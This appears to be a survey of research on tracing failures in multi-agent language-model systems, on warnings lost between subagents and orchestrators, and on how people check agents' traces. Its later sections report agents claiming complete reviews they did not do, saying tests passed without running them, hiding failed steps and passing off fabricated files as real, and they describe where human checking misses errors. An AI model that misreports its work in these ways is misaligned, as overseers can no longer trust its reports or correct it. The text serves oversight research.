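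## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

When a team of agents fails, any of several agents may have caused the failure, dozens of steps before the wrong answer appears. Finding the responsible agent and step is called failure attribution. An overseer who blames the wrong agent may rewrite instructions that were fine and leave the real fault unfixed.

### Two rules for assigning blame

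Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive step, which is the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success. In symbols:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0 }

Here τ is the run, and Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Everything before step t stays the same, and the definition assumes that the later agents respond correctly to the corrected action.

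Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

A run can still recover from an error if another agent has the job of catching it. If that agent misses the error, the blame falls on that agent.

In an invented run, a user asks in 2026 how old a certain bridge is.

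| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the search agent when the bridge opened |
| 2 | Search agent | Reports 1932, although its source gives 1923 |
| 3 | Calculator | Subtracts 1932 from 2026 and gets 94 |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the year without opening the source, although its instructions are to compare every fact with its source |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Tells the user that the bridge is 94 years old |

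Correcting step 2 would have produced the right answer, 103. Correcting step 4 would have too, if the orchestrator had then sent the search agent back to its source. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the earlier of these steps caused the failure, so the search agent is responsible. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the checker is responsible, because the run could still have recovered until step 4. If the team had no checker, the search agent would be responsible under both rules.

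Both repairs are worth making, and fixing the checker may be more urgent if it approves everything it receives. But an overseer who reads that "the search agent caused 40% of failures" needs to know which rule produced the figure. Chen and colleagues' formula is also hard to apply literally because a lucky recovery is nearly always possible, so in practice someone has to judge when a run was beyond saving.

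### How far experts agree

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems on questions that required web searches, files or code. A program assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and each produced one of the failures. The other 58 failures came from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents.

Three experts in AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each failure, they named one agent, one step and a reason, and noted whether they were unsure. The work took 84.3 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. It was difficult partly because an expert might have to revisit a website to check whether an agent had missed the information or the site had never contained it. The experts were unsure of 15–30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion.

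These labels don't strictly follow the definition of the decisive step. The annotation guideline allowed for "some subjectivity". When several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the one with the most serious mistake, but the decisive step is defined as the earliest mistake that changed the result. The guideline also didn't require the experts to correct the step and run the system again, so a Who&When label is an expert's opinion about whether doing so would have changed the result.

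Chen and colleagues followed a similar procedure for TraceElephant, their dataset of 220 failures from three systems, and measured how well the experts agreed before they discussed their answers. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two people sort 100 answers into "right" and "wrong", and each uses both labels equally often. By chance they would disagree on about 50. If they disagree on 20, alpha is about 1 − 20/50 = 0.6, although they agree on 80% of the answers.

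The TraceElephant experts reached an alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They agreed far more than chance would predict, but their disagreement about the step was still about 36% of what chance would produce. Alpha requires at least two people to label the same trace, and Chen and colleagues describe dividing the traces among three annotators, so it is unclear how many traces these figures cover.

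For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently judge every step of the same 289 traces and mark as many causes of failure as they liked. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. The work took 346 hours. Each expert needed about 31 minutes for a Magentic-One trace and 14 minutes for a shorter one from an automatically assembled team.

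Many failures have several reasonable explanations, according to In and colleagues. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. Their argument is plausible, but some of the disagreement may only reflect how strict each expert was. These percentages, unlike alpha, also don't correct for agreement by chance.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, found similar problems when they reviewed the labels of 29 Magentic-One failures in Who&When. They considered 14 of the labels uncertain, and in 7 of those they found no clear error at the labelled step. Nine of the uncertain runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistakes. In five, blame was hard to divide between agents. During one attempt, for example, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't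 exist, and the agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

Uncertain labels also make it harder to measure how accurate a reader is. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time on Who&When's Magentic-One logs. The percentages are rough because there are so few cases, but a low score may be partly due to unreliable labels.

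None of these studies measured the experts' accuracy, because the experts' own labels served as the answer key. Even high agreement among the experts would not have established that their labels were correct, as the experiment on reasoning text showed.

### What a log of outputs leaves out

The Who&When logs show what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In the bridge example, such a log would show that the checker approved the year, but not whether it was told to verify the year or only the arithmetic, or whether it received the source. The missing inputs are a case of lost information. A subagent's inputs can also reveal what it left out of its summary.

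Chen and colleagues recorded the inputs with a program that sat between the agents and their language model and copied every request and response. They then removed parts of the traces to see how much worse a reader would do. The reader was a language model, GPT-4o, which could look up individual steps and knew the correct answer to the task or, for programming tasks, the test results. "Metadata" in the table means the task, the agents' roles, prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

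| What GPT-4o could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace (outputs, inputs and metadata) | 66% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate random guessing would be. Runs of the two general-purpose systems averaged about 20 and 29 calls to a language model, so picking a step at random would probably be right about 5% of the time. In Who&When, picking an agent at random is right 12% of the time for Magentic-One and 29% for the assembled teams.

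The paper reports that full traces improve step accuracy by up to 76%. This gain is relative. With full traces, GPT-4o named the correct step in 30% of cases, up from 17%, an increase of 13 percentage points. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) repeats the figure as "gains of up to 76.5%" without explaining that it is relative, and a reader could easily mistake it for the accuracy itself.

Inputs and metadata helped much more together than separately. Metadata alone added 2 points to step accuracy and inputs alone added 6, but together they added 13. This is probably because knowing what an agent received is most useful to someone who also knows what the agent was supposed to do with it. However, differences of a few points on 220 traces could be due to chance.

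Part of the gain may also come from how the experts assigned blame. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the right answer can depend on whether a later agent was supposed to catch the error, and the agents' instructions appear in the inputs and metadata. A reader who sees only outputs may notice the original mistake and still be marked wrong, because the outputs don't show that a later agent was responsible for catching it. The gain might have been smaller under Zhang and colleagues' rule.

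Chen and colleagues also estimate that developers cannot reliably identify the cause from the outputs in at least 21% of the 184 Who&When cases (about 39). If so, training the reader would not help in those cases. But they do not explain how they reached the estimate. In their one example, they recovered the missing inputs by rerunning the original system, which may not reproduce exactly what the agents saw the first time.

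Early mistakes were especially hard for GPT-4o to find. In Magentic-One runs from TraceElephant, it identified the step where the failure began 52% of the time when that step was in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it was in the first third. An error in the original plan may have no visible effect until much later. *AgentTrace* (2026) examined 173 mistakes by another language model used as a reader. In 47.4% of them, the model chose the step where the failure became visible, although its prompt identified that step and included an instruction to find the earliest cause.

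Longer logs make the task even harder. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Who&When in three ways: with the whole log at once, one step at a time, and by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell to almost zero with all three methods. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones would probably do better, and a full trace might help them more or less than it helped GPT-4o.

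### Re-running the system to test a suspected cause

To test a reader's diagnosis, one can restore the system to the moment before the suspected step, correct that step, and let the agents continue. The definition of the decisive step describes this counterfactual test.

Chen and colleagues tried a limited version. GPT-4o proposed up to three steps that might have caused each failure. They replayed the run to each of these steps, changed the request to steer the agent away from the mistake, and watched the next three steps. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% for identifying the step and from 65.9% to 66.7% for identifying the agent. The gain for the step is about six more traces out of 220, which could easily be luck. Because the replays stopped after those three steps, the test showed whether the agents' behaviour improved but not whether the task would have succeeded.

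Ma and colleagues tested suspected causes of failure by correcting them and continuing the run. For each attempt within a failed run, GPT-4o proposed a cause and rewrote the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions, and the system then ran three times from that point. They counted a cause as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the new instruction but made little or no further progress. Across 234 suspected causes on Magentic-One, they confirmed 21%, partly confirmed 7% and refuted 20%. The other 53% were inconclusive, often because the agents had not carried out the correction.

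One of GPT-4o's refuted diagnoses, for a question about a train timetable, was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the correction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, which the agent had no tool for. The researchers later added that tool and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, after which the system could solve three of the inconclusive cases.

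A successful re-run can still be luck, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try with no correction at all. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, handle this with a placebo. They run the system five times from the suspected step with the corrected action and five times with the original one, and subtract:

causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

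If the correction succeeds four times out of five and the original action succeeds once out of five, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points. A useless diagnosis would score about zero.

One study tested 13 recent language models on 62 failures in a simulated back office for an online shop. Each model was given the complete run, which averaged 66 steps, and could replace one action at one step. The best model scored 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Any repair that works earns credit, wherever it is made, so in the bridge example a model could do well by correcting the checker without detecting that the search agent had misread the year.

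Re-running can also expose benchmarks that a trivial strategy can beat. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always blaming the last step is right 67–96% of the time on existing test suites. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, this strategy did little better than chance. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

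In a second test, five language models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action, such as a refund or an email, before it took effect. They didn't know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but did worst as a live supervisor. An overseer who has to approve actions in advance may therefore learn little from a model's record of explaining past failures.

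Replays are only possible when the starting conditions can be restored. Canale and Soulis's simulated shop always responds the same way, and they checked that every replay matched the original run exactly before changing anything. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists common obstacles outside such environments, including hidden state, irreversible actions and external services that change. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the match between the original and reconstructed conditions as something to check before drawing conclusions from a re-run.

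Many researchers still judge causes from the log alone. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes one method that defines the decisive step by what correcting it would achieve, but has a language model estimate this from the log. It argues that any claim about why an agent failed should come with a re-run from the same saved state. It also describes Who&When Pro, a dataset made by replaying successful runs up to a certain point and inserting one error. The cause is then known without expert opinion, although planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

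### Whether people would benefit from full traces

The comparison between outputs and full traces used language models as readers. No published experiment seems to have had people diagnose the same failures with and without the agents' inputs. A tired person can do worse with more information, and full traces are much longer than outputs alone. Experts already needed about half an hour to diagnose some failures, even though they knew that every run had failed, which an overseer often has to find out first.

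The nearest human comparison is *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested an interface for reading traces on 12 developers of multi-agent systems. Each developer had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed run from detailed logs and another from similar logs with added summaries of the plans and actions. They reported 2.25 failures on average with the logs alone and 3.67 with the summaries, and their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. But the study had no answer key, so some of the extra failures may not have been real. It also tested the effect of organising the information differently, not the effect of including the agents' inputs.

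Developers still have good reason to record inputs, even if overseers don't routinely read them. An overseer with a specific suspicion can look up what one agent received without reading the whole trace, and a re-run usually requires the inputs too. To properly compare views with and without inputs, researchers could give participants failures whose causes a replay has confirmed, and show the inputs to only half of the participants.

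Totals over many failures may be more useful than individual verdicts for deciding which agent to improve. GPT-4o rarely found the right step in the 58 Magentic-One failures in Who&When, but with each of the three methods tested, it correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. A random choice among the four agents in that comparison would be right 25% of the time. Totals are useful only if the reader's mistakes don't consistently favour one agent, so an overseer should first check a sample of the verdicts by re-running the system.

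## What is lost when agents report upward

A full trace helps to diagnose a failure, but many overseers read only the report an agent writes when it finishes. In a team of agents, a subagent reads the output of a tool, such as a web page or a test result, and summarises it for the orchestrator, which combines the summaries into a report for the user. Each hand-off has to leave something out and can also introduce something false.

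### One warning and three hand-offs

In an invented example, a user asks for the last ferry from an island on Sunday 11 October.

| Stage | Text | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | Last sailing 18:40. Summer timetable, ends 30 September. | |
| Subagent's summary | The last ferry is at 18:40, though times can change. | Softened: an end date became a vague doubt |
| Orchestrator's synthesis | Last ferry: 18:40 | Dropped |
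| Report to the user | I confirmed that the last ferry on 11 October is at 18:40. | Replaced by an invented check |

Three faults can produce a bad report. The first is omission, where an agent leaves out something the reader needed, as the orchestrator did with the subagent's doubt. The second is honest error, where an agent states something false that is consistent with what it received. For example, if the subagent had written "checked for 11 October", the orchestrator could have repeated this in good faith. The third is fabrication, where an agent states something that nothing it received supports, such as the confirmation in the last row. An overseer needs to see the agent's inputs as well as its outputs to tell an honest error from a fabrication.

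Small losses add up over several hand-offs. If each of the three keeps a warning 80% of the time, the share that reaches the user is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

About half the warnings arrive. This estimate multiplies the shares kept at each hand-off, which assumes that the losses are independent. If every hand-off tended to lose the same obscure warnings, the first would remove them and most of the others would get through, so nearly 80% could arrive. The worst hand-off also limits how many can arrive. If a subagent keeps only half the warnings, even a perfect orchestrator can't deliver more than half without going back to the source.

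### Warnings that weaker subagents leave out

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured the first of these losses. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, answer 180 two-choice questions about fictional facts from a store of files, with Claude Opus 5 as the orchestrator. The files included a true record and a false one, and a careful reader could see that the false record's origin was doubtful.

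When Opus 5 read the files itself, it pointed out the problem all 180 times and gave the false answer once. Guessing would be wrong half the time. Opus 5 then had to rely on summaries from a subagent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper and weaker model. The summaries kept the warning in only 96 of 180 cases, and Opus 5 gave the false answer 75 times.

Opus 5 was wrong in 21 of the 96 cases where the summary kept the warning (22%) and in 54 of the 84 where it didn't (64%). This suggests that losing the warning led to more errors, but the researchers did not control which summaries kept it. In a second version of the test, with a different false record, only 55 of the 180 summaries kept the warning. The orchestrator was wrong in 4 of those 55 cases (7%) and in 16 of the other 125 (13%), a difference that could be due to chance. A warning in a summary also seems less effective than the record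 itself, since Opus 5 was still wrong in 22% of the cases where it had one in the first version.

The paper's title overstates how closely the weaker model determines the result. In the first version, Haiku working alone gave the false answer 136 times, so the orchestrator avoided many of its subagent's errors. In the second version, the orchestrator avoided almost none (it made 20 errors, and Haiku alone made 22).

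An orchestrator has little chance of correcting a summary when it can't see the source. In a simulation, Wang and Mannby gave five models only another agent's report. When that agent had been misled, the models repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the source, they made no errors in 780 trials. The mistakes they made without the source were honest errors by the definition above, because their answers matched the only evidence they had.

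### Subagents as strong as the orchestrator

Nearly all the added error disappeared when the subagent was the same model as the orchestrator. The table shows how often the orchestrator gave the false answer. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool, and the researchers built the third system themselves.

| System | Weaker subagent | Equal subagent | Orchestrator reading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 of 180 (11%) | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
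| Codex | 44 of 180 (24%) | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Researchers' own system | 553 of 900 (61%) | 11 of 540 (2%) | 0 of 540 |

Delegating the reading also caused no errors on these questions in either product when the store contained no false record, even with the weaker subagent.

On a different task, losses occurred even when the orchestrator and subagents were equally strong. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on facts such as the publication years of books and the growth rates of national economies. Some facts dated from before the models' training cutoffs and some from after. In the delegated set-ups, the same model served as orchestrator and subagents. Only the subagents could search the web, and the orchestrator saw only their final answers.

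| Set-up | Older facts correct | Recent facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with web access | 77% | 75% |
| Delegation required | 77% | 66% |
| Delegation optional | 74% | 64% |

The row without web access shows the score that agents could reach from memory and guesswork alone. Delegation did little harm on the older facts, but it lowered scores on recent ones by 9 to 11 points. The delegated teams could run more searches in total than the single agent, so a lower search limit can't explain the loss.

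Some errors began with the orchestrator's requests. GPT-5, acting as orchestrator, had to find the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. It instead asked its subagent about the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, and GPT-5 passed that answer on. When GPT-5 delegated questions about recent books and specified what kind of work the title was, it named the right kind only 4–6% of the time.

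A second case combines two of the faults. GPT-5, the orchestrator, told a subagent that *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, was a film. The subagent found evidence of the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted the guess. The subagent fabricated its answer, and the orchestrator made an honest error in accepting it, though the orchestrator's bad request had started the problem.

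Subagents also sometimes failed to report that a website had refused to let them open a page, so the orchestrator could send another subagent to the same page. On questions where an agent met such a refusal, single agents got about 73% right, compared with 54% when delegation was required and 52% when it was optional. These figures don't isolate the effect of unreported refusals, because refusals may have occurred on different questions in each set-up.

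Orchestrators also occasionally overruled a correct answer. One rejected the right publication year, 2016, because it recalled the year as 2022. Orchestrators challenged only 0.2–0.3% of correct answers. They more often sent the same question out again after receiving a correct answer, which wastes effort but doesn't necessarily change the result.

The two studies are compatible, because a strong subagent can summarise its source accurately and still be answering a badly written request. Wang and Mannby's subagents searched a small store that contained the answer, while Stojanovska and colleagues' orchestrators had to describe unfamiliar things to subagents that then searched the open web. Required delegation beat the single agent in 10 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, and lost in 21. The weakest model, Qwen, improved with delegation in six of its eight combinations, by as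 much as 25 points.

### What closing reports contain

In the last hand-off, the agent reports to the person. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with logs of what they had done in 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. A typical session contained 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and a typical final message made four claims. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions.

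This figure is not alarming by itself, because a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. The study does not measure how many of the missing actions a developer needed to know about. But reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions, so an overseer can't treat a short report as a sign that something went wrong.

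The researchers also had a language model try to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the report alone. Its average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The score, F1, combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that the reader listed. A reader who correctly listed four actions from a session of 59 would score only:

2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13

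The low average may therefore come mostly from short reports rather than false ones. The paper doesn't give a baseline score for a reader who guesses a typical mix of actions without seeing the report.

Agents also often state a plan before they start, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether the final report follows the plan or the actual work. They reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of broad action types and calculated:

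score = LCS(report, plan) / |report| − LCS(report, log) / |report|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, and |report| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test, but only reads and edits. If it reports all three steps, the score is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

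Across 2,327 sessions, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. The score rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. This is worrying because an overseer most needs an accurate report when the agent has changed course. However, some of the correlation may come from the measures themselves, since a log with few kinds of action will contain less of any plan and less of any report. The researchers adjusted for sequence length, which only partly corrects for this.

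### Reports of work that never happened

Some final messages in these sessions described work that the log did not contain. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. Another said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log contained no command to do so.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say how common such claims are. They had a language model check the claims against the logs, and a person then checked 99 of its verdicts. The model found support for 66 of these claims and the person for 36, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The 99 claims were not a simple random sample, so the person's results can't be used to estimate the rate across all reports either. The study gives good evidence of omission but can't reliably separate honest error from fabrication.

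Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made the check easier by testing a claim that can be verified from a log. They asked 12 recent models to review a set of files and describe the scope of their review. The five tasks included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team. All the files fitted within each model's memory limit. A program counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. A language model then judged whether the agent had disclosed any missed files in its final message and saved report.

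Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In those incomplete reviews:

- 52.8% falsely claimed to have read everything.
- 27.5% didn't mention the gap.
- 19.6% admitted it.

The first two groups make up the 80.4% that the researchers call misleading. Individual models misled in 59% to 96% of their incomplete reviews. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates probably don't apply to everyday work.

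The false claims often hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

This design separates omissions from explicit false claims. When an agent working alone makes a false claim, the claim conflicts with its own log, so the error cannot have come from another agent, although the agent may have lost track of what it had read. Smyth and colleagues do not infer any intention to deceive. They also describe agents that did read a flawed proof and then approved it, restating the faulty step in its correct form. Such an agent may have recognised a familiar argument without checking the proof as written, which would make the approval an honest error.

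Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested more directly for fabrication by making tasks impossible. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a total of 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the agents disclosed what had happened.

| Obstacle | Result | Average share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | It did not report the failure | 62.5% |
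| The agent could not open the file, but a similar one was available | It used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| The agent had no download tool | It did not report the failure | 72.1% |
| The agent had no download tool | It created a file and passed it off as the real one | 22.3% |
| The document did not exist | It created a file and passed it off as the real one | 45.0% |

The table distinguishes hiding a failure, silently switching sources and inventing a document. An agent that creates a document and presents it as a download is very unlikely to be repeating someone else's mistake. In another case, an agent gave a specific dose of a medicine just after its own log recorded "Dose found: None". The researchers call all of this deception, which they define as a difference between the report and the run, regardless of motive. Their figures also describe older models under artificial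 obstacles. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, labelled the files it made as synthetic when the document did not exist, so it never passed one off as real.

Users describe the same problem outside experiments. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. They found 6,623 reported failures and sorted them into 23 categories. In 679 of these failures (10.3%), the agent had reported an action it never took. One agent said it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged.

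These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents make false reports. When the researchers later described the failures to 73 users, the categories most of them had experienced were not the ones Reddit users reported most often. People can also complain only about the false reports they discover. Complaints rarely include the agent's inputs, so they usually can't show whether the agent invented a false claim or repeated one it was given.

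### More coverage and fewer admissions

Delegation could improve reports simply by getting more of the work done. To test this, Smyth and colleagues ran a separate experiment with six models on the same five review tasks. They required subagents in 600 runs, prohibited them in another 600, and otherwise left the tasks unchanged. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

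| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files covered | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Falsely claimed to be complete | 207 | 98 |
| Did not mention the gap | 69 | 85 |
| Admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegation improved the work. With subagents, all six models read more and found more of the planted defects, and the share of reviews that were misleading fell from 46% (276 reviews) to 31% (183 reviews).

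But when a review was incomplete, the user was less likely to find out. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and agents almost never admitted the gaps. This doesn't necessarily mean that delegation made agents less honest, because the remaining incomplete reviews may have had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook, and an orchestrator may never have learned that a subagent skipped a file. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

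The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right. The researchers combined what the orchestrator and its subagents had read, then compared the total with the final report, so a false claim of completeness could have started with the orchestrator or a subagent. To find out which, they would need to check each subagent's summary against its log, and the orchestrator's report against the summaries it received.

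### Asking for bad news

The simplest remedy is to tell agents to report problems. Guo and colleagues instructed three models not to guess and to report anything that went wrong. The share of failures the models hid fell from 64–83% to 25–50%.

The required answer format also affected whether agents reported failures. Many of the tasks demanded a strict format, such as one option from a list, which leaves no obvious place to say that a file wouldn't open. Removing that requirement lowered the share of failures that went unreported from 88–95% to 48–73%. Developers often use strict formats so that one program can read another's output. Adding a field for problems would take little work, though the study did not test it.

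Stojanovska and colleagues had less success when they told subagents to list the pages they couldn't open. When delegation was required, GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic figures rose from 35% to 44%, but GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 73% to 64%. Each percentage comes from only 30 prompts, so both changes could be due to chance. Even at 44%, GPT-5 was far below the 89% it scored when it searched by itself. An orchestrator that is told about a blocked page still has to find the answer another way.

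Training might help more than instructions, but it has not yet solved the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI trained its models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

A subagent can also send the orchestrator the evidence itself. In a small test by Wang and Mannby, the orchestrator gave the false answer in 15 of 40 cases when it received ordinary summaries. The number fell to 3 of 40 when the subagent had to quote the original record, and to 1 of 40 when the instructions only warned that the files might be unreliable. With so few cases, the test can't show which remedy is better. Quoting also lets an overseer compare the quotation with the source. Sending everything the subagent saw would preserve even more information, but would fill the orchestrator's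 memory with the material that delegation was supposed to keep out.

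## People checking the work of agents

An overseer who doubts an agent's report can open the trace and check the work. The studies of failed runs mostly used language models to read the traces, but a few recent experiments used people. In the two experiments that counted missed errors, people failed to catch 46% and 61% of the faulty work, even though they could see the full trace or the code.

### Three studies of one agent's trace

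*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested people on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works through a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Magentic-UI's standard display lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, beside screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

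In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. They got a wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

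In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items as added to the cart, but the agent had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it. Checking the cart would have helped more than rereading the log, because the error was in the log itself.

Some people noticed an error and accepted it anyway. One saw that the agent had found five of the six relevant recipes and thought that was probably good enough. The counts therefore measure how well people and the agent did together, not how many errors people can detect. There is also no chance level to compare them with.

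The second study added shorter summaries to the long trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order, a cited summary briefly explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm.

| Summary | Correct when the agent was wrong | Correct when the agent was right | Correct overall | Average time |
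|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Guessing at random among the three options would be right at least a third of the time. Calling every answer wrong would score about 66% overall, because the agent was wrong in two of every three runs. Only the specification led to a higher score. Each summary also had different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier.

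People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst. A flowchart can show that an agent opened a museum's website, found a price and multiplied it by four, without showing that it was the wrong price.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. The redesigned interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as choosing the most common breed when a question about dogs didn't name one. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot.

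Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with each display, and could use the web. Half of the agent's answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The output counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| | Standard display | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
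| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a correct output | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong output | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of wrong outputs with both interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. They caught errors about 41 seconds faster with the redesigned interface, but with so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

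The redesign's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people felt 1.4 points less sure after accepting a wrong output than after accepting a correct one, so a low confidence rating was a useful warning. With the redesigned interface, they felt about equally sure in both cases. These averages include only 11 wrong acceptances per display, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

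One likely reason is that the interface organised the agent's account without checking it. The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand, following the agent's own reasoning, so readers saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The links made it quicker to find the evidence behind a claim, but readers still had to decide which claims to doubt. Many checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

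The links also couldn't show what the agent had failed to look for. One participant said they could check whether individual facts were right but had to trust that the search was complete. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may also have made the scores more similar. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised confidence, but they did not test a version without the ticks.

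### Where checking breaks down

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded each stage of checking in more detail. Its 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

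Each task came with automatic checks that the code had to pass. In the visible failures, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem, and people readily identified the fault. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, so people couldn't distinguish it from correct code by the results alone. The instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code themselves.

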